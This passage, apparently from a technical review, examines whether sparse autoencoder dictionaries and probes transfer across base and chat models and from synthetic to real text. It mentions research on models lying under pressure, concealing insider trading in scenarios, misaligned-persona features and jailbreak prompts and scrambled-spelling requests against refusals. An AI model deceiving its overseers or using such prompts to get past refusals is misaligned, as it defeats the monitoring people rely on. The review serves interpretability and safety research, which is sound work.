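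Measuring how similar the base and fine-tuned models' activations are takes little compute and needs no dictionary, so it is a useful first check on a new fine-tune. Two models are too few to show how low the similarity can fall before transfer fails. Kutsyk and colleagues ran every test on the text the SAEs were fitted on, so their results isolate the effect of changing the weights but don't show how well the Mistral SAE would work on the mathematics problems the fine-tuned model is meant to solve.

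How well a base model's dictionary transfers also depends on the layer. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) fitted SAEs on every layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, tested them on the chat version with 4,000 conversations, and found no significant degradation except at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Its base SAEs transferred to the instruction-tuned version at all but the deepest of the six layers tested. Since the two models work very differently, base dictionaries probably transfer poorly at the final layer in general. Activations there are closest to the model's output, which fine-tuning is meant to change.

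In *Llama Scope*, a middle-layer SAE increased the base model's loss by 0.162 on ordinary text, but the chat model's loss by only 0.090 on conversations. *Llama Scope* cautions that the SAE isn't necessarily better suited to the chat model, because predictions on conversations may just be less sensitive to reconstruction errors. Measuring how much the SAE increases the base model's loss on the same conversations would help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the weights.

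### The comparison on six models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of fine-tuning the model. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion. For each, they fitted TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths, on 2 billion tokens of web text run through the base model. They then measured FVU for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the chat model on the same kind of conversations.

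Switching the text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Either way, the change of text accounted for roughly two thirds of the total increase. The Qwen2.5 SAEs got only slightly worse at each step, which they attribute to Qwen's base models having seen a lot of conversation in pretraining. If so, text sampled from such a base model should also contain more conversation, and may be better for fitting a chat dictionary than text sampled from other base models.

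They also fitted SAEs on the chat models, using conversations. On conversations, the base SAEs' FVU was about 9% worse than the chat SAEs', slightly more than the 7% to 8% the base SAEs lost when moved from web text to chats. If the figures are on the same scale, the chat SAEs reconstruct conversations slightly better than the base SAEs reconstruct web text, so harder text does not explain the loss. The true loss from transfer could be larger, because the chat SAEs were fitted on only a quarter as much text as the base SAEs.

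The comparison does not test the chat model on web text, so it cannot show whether the weights matter less there. It also uses replies from many different chatbots, whereas a deployed model mostly processes its own. G. and Lindsey found that chat models process their own replies differently, so testing the chat model on its own replies could make the effect of the weights look larger.

### Do chat models reuse old features?

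Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity between the base and chat models' activations only partly explains why a base dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations well. They ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and found that the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They propose feature drift as the explanation, meaning that fine-tuning mostly keeps the same set of features but changes when each one fires.

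They tested this on the tokens where the activations differed. For a token with activations $x_{base}$ and $x_{chat}$, let $\hat{x}_{chat}$ be the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and let $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$ be the sets of latents active in each model. They calculated an error ratio and an overlap ratio:

$$\text{ER}=\frac{\|x_{chat}-\hat{x}_{chat}\|^2}{\|x_{chat}-x_{base}\|^2},\qquad \text{IR}=\frac{|F_{base}\cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base}\cup F_{chat}|}$$

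The error ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, where a value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The overlap ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, the two models share about 18 of them at a ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at a ratio of 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the same dictionary describes both models, but with different latents active.

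The error ratio mainly confirms that the SAE still works on these tokens. They were selected for having a cosine below 0.9, so almost any reasonably accurate SAE would score below 1. If two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is $2(1-0.9)=0.2$ times their squared length. An SAE with an error of 0.1 times the squared length would then have an error ratio of 0.5, and a lower cosine would make the ratio smaller still.

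The selection also lowers the overlap ratio, since activations that point in different directions usually activate different latents. A useful baseline would be the overlap after adding random noise to a base activation until the cosine falls to the same level. Even an overlap below this baseline would not establish that fine-tuning added no features, because an SAE that represents a missing feature with several other latents would give the same result.

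### The refusal example

Galichin and colleagues' most specific evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In a test like the one Kissane and colleagues ran on Qwen, they rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction from the base SAE latents most related to refusal. They made two lists of these latents, one from the base model's activity and one from the chat model's.

The 64 latents chosen from the chat model's activity gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real one. Those chosen from the base model's activity gave a similarity of 0.34, and only five latents were in both sets. Interventions on the chat model suggested that the latents chosen from its own activity play a part in refusal.

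A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach at most about 0.17, but it leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the remainder might be a feature the base SAE lacks, either because fine-tuning created it or because web text contains few requests that call for a refusal. The earlier comparison of the Pile with chat logs supports the web-text explanation, because SAEs fitted on chats rebuilt the refusal direction better even when they were fitted to the base model.

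The chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a newline. Some latents may therefore have appeared on only one list because of the format rather than the weights. Running the base model on the same template would separate the two effects, although the base model may have seen few such templates in training.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, also reused a base model's SAE. The SAE had 2.1 million latents and was fitted on documents from the pretraining distribution run through the base version of GPT-4o. The researchers then applied it to conversations with post-trained versions. According to Galichin and colleagues, the study found that features for a "misaligned persona" were already present in the base model and that fine-tuning on harmful content amplified them. So a base dictionary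 can reveal important effects of fine-tuning, at least when it is very wide and the relevant features existed before fine-tuning.

### Looking for features that only the chat model has

A base dictionary is a poor tool for finding features that the base model lacks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that looks at both models together. A crosscoder takes in the activations of the base and chat models on the same token and computes a single set of latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

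$$\hat{x}_{base}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base},\qquad \hat{x}_{chat}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat}$$

Here $f_j$ is the value of latent *j*, and the formulas leave out constant terms. If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers call such a latent chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this test can give false positives. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The length of the decoder directions suggested that 3,176 latents were chat-only, but most of these represented something also present in the base model.

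The sparsity penalty causes the problem. It multiplies each latent's value by the combined length of its two directions:

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\|+\|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1, and the latent's value is 3. A single shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that activate together, each with value 3, add 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two model-specific ones. The penalty can also shrink a base direction to zero when the concept is present but weaker in the base model.

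To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues took each latent's chat direction and asked how well it explained each model's activations. For target vectors *y* from one of the models, they found the scale β that minimises

$$\sum_x\|\beta\,f_j(x)\,d_j^{chat}-y(x)\|^2$$

The base model's β divided by the chat model's should be near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for a shared one. They calculated this ratio with the crosscoder's reconstructions as targets to detect concepts split between two latents, and again with its reconstruction errors as targets to detect directions that had shrunk to zero.

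They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of penalising their size. Splitting a shared latent in two now uses two active latents instead of one, so training favours keeping it shared. This crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and most passed the test. They included latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. The same problem with the original penalty appeared in two Llama models and in a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained separately.

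### How many chat features are new?

The figure of 134 is probably too low. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, which is more than a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 on the chat model alone. Features also compete in an ordinary dictionary, but in a crosscoder those present in both models have an extra advantage. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

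Two simpler methods found far more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) fitted one SAE on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the two models' activations. They also added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The SAE fitted on differences closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

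Dumas and colleagues also looked for latents in a base SAE that explained the chat model's activations much better than the base model's. These latents were not interpretable, which counts against the idea that existing features account for most of what chat training does. But they list several other possible reasons for the result, including interference from template tokens and a base SAE that was too small or trained too briefly.

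None of these methods can show whether a chat-specific latent is a new feature or an old one that now fires in new contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge for crosscoders. Their results are compatible with this kind of feature drift and contain some evidence of it. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, as if the two models used the same feature for different purposes. To distinguish new features from old ones, a researcher could look for each chat-only direction in several base SAEs fitted on varied text. A close match would indicate an old feature. Finding no match would be weaker evidence of a new one, because rare features often fail to get a latent.

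Chat-specific latents also depend heavily on the format of the text. About 40% of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mostly on the template tokens that separate the turns. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, they recovered about as much of the chat model's behaviour as by adding the more chat-specific half of the latents they tested. A dictionary fitted on web text, or on a base model's free-running samples, would have few or no examples of these tokens. A researcher with no real conversations could at least supply the tokens by putting ordinary text into the chat template.

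Who wrote the replies seems to matter less for this kind of analysis. Minder and colleagues repeated their experiments with the original crosscoder on replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Gemma did not write, and got results similar to those on Gemma's own replies. The experiments tested which latents affect the model's predictions, so they don't show that dictionaries fitted separately on the two sets of replies would match.

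Narrow fine-tuning is harder to study because it may change only a few features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so that features found in only one model need not compete with shared ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reserves latents and trains them on the differences between the models' activations. It found a relevant latent for all ten models tested, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, while BatchTopK crosscoders did so for four or five, depending on their sparsity. Even a dictionary fitted on both models can miss what fine-tuning added, so good average reconstruction with the base model's dictionary does not rule out a new behaviour in the fine-tuned model.

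## Testing on a task: classifiers fitted on synthetic text and used on real text

A dictionary can have good reconstruction and well-matched latents without being useful, so a more practical test is to use it for a task, such as detecting requests for help with a crime. Researchers run labelled texts through the model and train a probe to predict the labels from the dictionary's latents. Training the probe on synthetic text and scoring it on real text shows whether what it learned carries over.

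The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A dense probe uses all the numbers in the raw activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few latents. To choose the latents, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ranked them by how much their average value differs between the two classes:

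$$\Delta_i=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[f_i\mid\text{positive}]-\mathbb{E}[f_i\mid\text{negative}]\,\right|$$

A probe can reveal losses that barely change reconstruction scores. Suppose activations have a total variance of 1,000, and equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests differ only along one direction, where harmful requests have the value 1 and harmless ones −1. That direction has a variance of 1, so dropping it raises a dictionary's FVU by only 0.001, but no probe can then use the reconstructions to distinguish the two kinds of request.

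### When the dictionary is not to blame

The probe can also cause a low score on real text. In this invented example, a researcher trains a probe to find email addresses, and both latents are close to zero on text that contains none.

| Latent | Average value, synthetic addresses | Average value, real addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Any email address | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Placeholder addresses | 3.0 | 0.1 |

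A probe limited to one latent will use the one for placeholder addresses, because that latent best separates the synthetic examples. The probe will then miss nearly all real addresses, even though the dictionary contains a good latent for them.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question from the text it is given. They selected the latents using SQuAD, a standard reading dataset, and tested them on other data, including synthetic equations with missing variables. At layer 20, the SAE had latents that worked well on the equations, on yes/no questions and on questions about celebrities, but these were not the latents they had selected using SQuAD.

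CoLA's labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from this grammar dataset, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority verdict more often than a dense probe did. A probe can therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer, which is another reason to give less weight to the FaithfulSAE dictionaries' results on CoLA.

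Synthetic training data has a further problem if a language model wrote only one of the two classes. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. A fraud probe trained on generated scams and genuine everyday messages could likewise learn to detect generated text. Generating both classes in the same way avoids this, but the scams may still be unlike real ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting false statements by language models, makes the same point about artificially created errors, whose mix depends on how they were created.

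### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a post on negative results for SAEs. They had expected sparse probes to work better than dense ones on unfamiliar text, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. They tested this with probes for harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

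The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from training. The shift here is between sets of prompts rather than from synthetic to real text, but the test works the same way.

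Dense probes scored 1.0 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the new ones. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probes.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations.

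| SAE | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was 27 times larger on the new prompts, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of it. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. But the information may have survived, and the probe may have relied on clues that worked only on the training prompts. Training another probe on labeled reconstructions of the new prompts would distinguish these explanations.

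It is unclear how much the sparse probes' failure counts against SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the dictionary lacks important directions and that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that sparse probes might not generalise much better even with a perfect SAE. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they use only a few concepts, which is a separate question from whether the dictionary is right. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that such a large gap still suggests that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

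This dispute matters less when a dictionary fitted on sampled text is compared with another dictionary. Both probes then have the same limit on the number of latents, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the dictionaries.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. An early version had questions only among the harmless prompts, which the researchers noticed because a latent for question marks separated the classes so well. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main tests. The dense probes also benefited from the cleaning, so the final scores may understate the value of the SAEs.

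### Which chat text to fit on

Smith and colleagues also compared ways of fitting SAEs for a chat model. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were fitted to the chat model's activations on pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. The researchers suspected that these SAEs lacked features specific to chat. They tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data, including the model's own rollouts, and fine-tuning the existing SAEs on the same data.

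Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount. Starting from a different SAE, or reinitialising some latents so that they could learn chat features, made no clear difference to the probes. Smith and colleagues recommend fitting an SAE on pretraining text and then fine-tuning it on a little chat data, the approach that Google later used for Gemma Scope 2.

Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fitting text did not clearly help either. If harmful requests lacked good latents only because they were rare, adding more of them should have helped. But the experiment was noisy and the fine-tuning was short, so the result does not rule out rarity as the cause.

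These results favour chat text over web text but do not show that the replies should come from the model itself. Showing that would require a comparison with an SAE fitted on the same prompts with someone else's replies. Harmful intent is also a poor test of the replies, because the probe uses only the prompt. It worked nearly as well on the single token that closes the user's turn as on the whole prompt. A task that depends on the reply, such as detecting false statements, would be more informative.

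### Personal information in messages to Rakuten

SAE probes did better in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report by the interpretability company Goodfire. Its customer Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire could not train the probes on real messages because it had to protect users' privacy, so it trained them on text generated by a language model and tested them on real messages in English and Japanese.

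The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the agent. Goodfire had fitted the SAE, which has 32,768 latents, on FineWeb and Japanese web text, so only the labelled text was synthetic. This suits a researcher who has plenty of real text but cannot label it or use it to train a classifier.

Goodfire reports results on real messages mainly as a ranking by recall, the share of personal details that each method found:

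| Compared with the SAE probe | Result according to Goodfire |
|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | SAE probe better, with a much smaller drop from synthetic to real text |
| Attention probes, which learn which tokens to focus on | SAE probe better |
| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal at marking the exact boundaries of each detail, SAE probe worse at finding at least half of it |

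Goodfire also gives an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that were correct. The SAE probe scored 96%, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 8B prompted to do the same task. This shows that reading the model's activations is useful, but it doesn't show that the SAE is, because a probe on raw activations reads them too.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and no independent test seems to have appeared. The result surprised Goodfire's researchers, who offer several explanations. The shift from synthetic to real text may have been larger than in earlier studies, and the SAE was narrower relative to the model, which may have reduced feature splitting. The task also required classifying each token instead of a whole prompt, and much of the text was in Japanese. On English synthetic text alone, SAE probes did not beat probes on raw activations.

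The choice of classifier may also have mattered. Goodfire tried several kinds and settled on a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both normally build decision trees, which test one input number at a time. This suits latents better than raw activations, whose individual numbers seldom have a single meaning. If Goodfire chose XGBoost for its score on synthetic text, a simpler linear probe might have scored lower there but transferred better to real text.

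Dense probes can also transfer from synthetic to real text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on synthetic data to recognise interactions that could lead to serious harm. In the ICML version of the paper, the probes' average AUROC on varied real-world data was above 0.91. Dense probes are therefore a strong alternative to a dictionary for this kind of task.

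### When the same concept looks different

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on a wider range of tasks, using Gemma 2 9B. For eight of these tasks, they changed only the text, which is called covariate shift. They translated three datasets into other languages, altered the names in others or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two language tests. Dense linear probes usually did better than SAE probes on the changed text.

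On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on English and not at all on French. Someone who saw only the English examples could have confidently given the latent a label that was much too broad.

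The researchers also checked whether the probes had relied on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on changed text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment, much less than the change of text had lowered it. The probes therefore did worse mainly because even relevant latents did not work on the changed text.

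A dictionary fitted on sampled text might have more latents like this. If a model writes about living rooms almost entirely in English, its samples contain few French examples from which the dictionary could learn a latent that covers both languages. The same could happen with spelling or tone.

New combinations of familiar features can also cause problems. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations in which certain features never occurred together, then tested the SAEs on those combinations. A text equivalent would be fitting a dictionary on legal French and misspelled French, then testing it on misspelled legal English.

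The SAEs often failed to identify which features were active. To find out whether the encoder was at fault, the researchers kept the decoder directions *W* but calculated the latents separately for each activation *x*:

$$f^*=\arg\min_f\ \tfrac12\|x-Wf\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$$

Recalculating the latents with the SAEs' learned directions did not close the gap, but the same calculation with the true directions recovered the features almost perfectly, so the SAEs had learned the wrong directions. The true directions in a real model are unknown, but directions from a dictionary fitted on real text could take their place. If recalculating the latents fixes a probe for a dictionary fitted on sampled text, the dictionary's encoder was the problem, and adjusting the encoder may be enough.

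### Probes trained on a model's own responses

A related question is whether a probe should be trained on the model's own responses or can use another model's. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Five chat models answered factual prompts, and another model with web search labelled the details in each answer as supported or not.

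A probe for Mistral-Small-24B worked about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or Llama-3.1-8B's, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02. Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers, where they typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their result on the original model's answers.

The type of answer used for training affected the probes' scores more than its source did. On long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Text of the right length and format from another source may therefore be better training data than a model's own text in the wrong format.

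This is somewhat surprising given G. and Lindsey's finding that a chat model represents uncertainty along different directions in its own replies and in another model's. Obeso and colleagues' cross-model probes could adjust the model's earlier layers during training, which may have compensated for the difference. Labelling errors could also hide a small advantage for the model's own responses. In a check with planted errors, the labelling method caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details.

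Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, also found that probes could classify text from other models, in their case using the activations of smaller open models. But these experiments used chat models' answers, so they don't show that a probe trained on a model's replies will work on documents written by people.

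Evidence on deception is mixed. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on lies the model had not itself told. They collected lies that open models told under pressure and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise their own. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, so using the model's own text was not enough to make the detectors generalise. The labels may have been part of the problem, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

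By contrast, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes detecting deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading. The probes were trained on simple data that included responses to role-playing scenarios. The two studies used different detectors and kinds of deception, so they do not show which training text is better.

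### Baselines for a fair test

None of these studies tested a dictionary fitted only on a model's own samples. That test would require a dense probe, a second dictionary fitted on the target text, and probes trained on real labels. The invented scores below are all AUROCs on the same held-out real text.

| Input to the probe | Trained on synthetic labels | Trained on real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.95 | 0.98 |
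| Latents, dictionary fitted on real text | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Latents, dictionary fitted on samples | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The sampled-text dictionary with synthetic labels scores 0.18 below the best dense probe. Measured with real labels, using any dictionary accounts for 0.02 of this gap, and fitting it on sampled text accounts for 0.08. Training the probe on synthetic text accounts for the remaining 0.08. If real labels had raised the sampled-text dictionary's score to 0.96, its latents would have been as useful as those of the real-text dictionary, and only the probe would need fixing.

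The dictionaries should match in the same ways as those in the reconstruction grid, and their probes should use the same number of latents. Running each probe with a few latents and then with all of them would show whether information has spread across more latents, as it did in Pythia.

SAE probes have to be compared with a strong dense probe. In an earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels, SAE probes looked useful, but the advantage disappeared once the two added stronger baselines. Their paper gives an example from 60 datasets. On 19.6% of them, SAE probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary dense probes, which read only the last token. This fell to 8.7% once the dense probes could also use the whole text.

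Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are another baseline that takes little compute. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) limited dense probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a small subset of these directions. On three deception datasets outside the training distribution, these probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test distribution. If principal components from sampled text transfer as well as dictionary latents do, a good probe score is little evidence that the dictionary found the right features.

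Labels for real text may be scarce, as they were for Rakuten, but a few hundred are enough to detect large differences. With 150 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02 by a standard formula. That is precise enough to detect a drop like the 0.08 in the example, but not to rank probes that differ by 0.01.

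## Testing transcoders and circuits on real text

A probe can work on real text if a few latents work there. A circuit also needs the connections between latents to matter in the same way as on the text where researchers found it. In a transcoder circuit, part of each connection is a fixed weight, but the rest depends on the text.

### What depends on the text

A direct connection from transcoder latent *i* to a later latent *j* has one fixed factor, $d_i\cdot e_j$, which is the dot product of *i*'s decoder direction and *j*'s encoder direction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call this factor a virtual weight in their methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and it is written $V_{ij}$ below.

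Latents also influence one another through attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. From a formula by Dunefsky and colleagues, the contribution of latent *i* at token *s* to latent *j* at token *t* through one head is

$$\alpha_{ts}\;z_i(s)\;(e_j^\top W d_i)$$

Here $z_i(s)$ is the latent's value at token *s*, $\alpha_{ts}$ is how strongly the head attends from *t* to *s*, and *W* is a fixed matrix of the head. The prompt determines $z_i$ and $\alpha_{ts}$, while the fitting text shaped $d_i$ and $e_j$. Any claim about which connections matter in general also depends on the text the researcher averages over.

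Fixed weights can still suggest what a latent responds to without any example text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a latent's encoder direction by the model's embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Polish and other European surnames. A narrow choice of examples can't skew a list like this. But the list covers only the direct effect of single tokens, so it reveals little about latents that depend on context.

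### Separating real connections from interference

Millions of latents share one activation space, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call these irrelevant weights interference. To filter them out, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two latents fire together on a dataset. They give two versions, the expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted version (TWERA):

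$$\text{ERA}_{ij}=V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\,z_i\,\mathbf{1}(z_j>0)\,],\qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij}=V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

ERA is the average contribution of latent *i* to latent *j* over all tokens, counting contributions only where *j* is active. TWERA averages the contribution over only the tokens where *j* is active, giving more weight to those where *j* activates strongly.

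In this invented example, every latent has the value 2 when it fires.

| Connection | Virtual weight | Tokens where both fire, samples | Tokens where both fire, corpus | ERA, samples | ERA, corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock opening → numbered list | 0.5 | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Medical term → drug name | 0.3 | 5% | 5% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first connection looks almost seven times as important as the second on sampled text but is a third as important on the corpus, although neither virtual weight has changed.

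TWERA helps explain the drop in ERA. Suppose the latent for numbered lists fires on 25% of sampled tokens and 5% of corpus tokens. The connection's TWERA is then 0.8 on the samples and 0.2 on the corpus, so in real text something other than a stock opening usually activates the list latent. If the list latent fired only alongside the stock-opening latent, TWERA would be 1.0 on both, and the drop in ERA would mean only that numbered lists are rarer in real text.

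Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 latents in an 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's own training data. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that never fired together. They think this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample may have missed the few tokens where a connection matters.

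Sampled text makes researchers more likely to miss a real connection between latents. If two latents fire together once per 100 million tokens of real text, and occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing no example in 150 million tokens is 22%. If the combination is ten times rarer in the model's samples, the chance rises to 86%. A researcher who saw no examples would probably discard the connection as interference. Strong negative weights are a problem on any text, because one latent may prevent the other from firing and leave no joint activations to count.

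A researcher who fitted a transcoder on samples can recompute both averages on real text without any more training, by running the text through the model.

### Why samples can't reveal harmful weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up from Anthropic, tests more directly whether a weight is interference. The researchers rewrote a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights and estimated how much each one affects the model's predictions over 537 million tokens of the training corpus. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect increased the loss by only 0.01 nats.

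They also tested whether particular weights improve the predictions, by removing a weight and checking whether the loss rises. The largest weight from the token "IN" to a next token makes "utions" more likely, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight can only make predictions on the training set worse.

The same test can't identify harmful weights on the model's own samples. Let *p* be the model's distribution over the next token and *q* its distribution after removing a weight. If the sampler draws the next token *v* from *p*, the average increase in loss from removing the weight is

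$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[\log p(v)-\log q(v)]=\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ge 0$$

On samples drawn at a temperature of 1 without truncation, every weight looks helpful or neutral on average. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" makes the model slightly more likely to write that combination, so it also helps predict it in the samples. The same applies when removing a latent, an attention head or a whole circuit. Testing whether a part of the model improves its predictions therefore requires real text, although samples are enough to show that it affects them.

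### Error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use an attribution graph to explain a model's output on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the difference between an MLP block's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. Adding these errors back makes the graph reproduce the model's output exactly on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is, so an exact match is not evidence that the transcoder works on real text. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so an explanation traced back from the output can't continue past them.

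In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software when the request was written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents. They say this may be unsurprising because the prompt was unlike typical text. A transcoder fitted on a model's clean samples could fail similarly on real users' typos.

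Two scores summarise how much of a graph the errors account for. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. In a chain of three steps where each node gets 80% of its input from the previous one and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is $0.8^3=0.51$. If errors rise to 30% at each step, completeness falls to 0.70 and the replacement score to 0.34.

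On a prompt about patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders fitted separately to each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The separate transcoders probably fall further behind on replacement because their explanations have more steps. On another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

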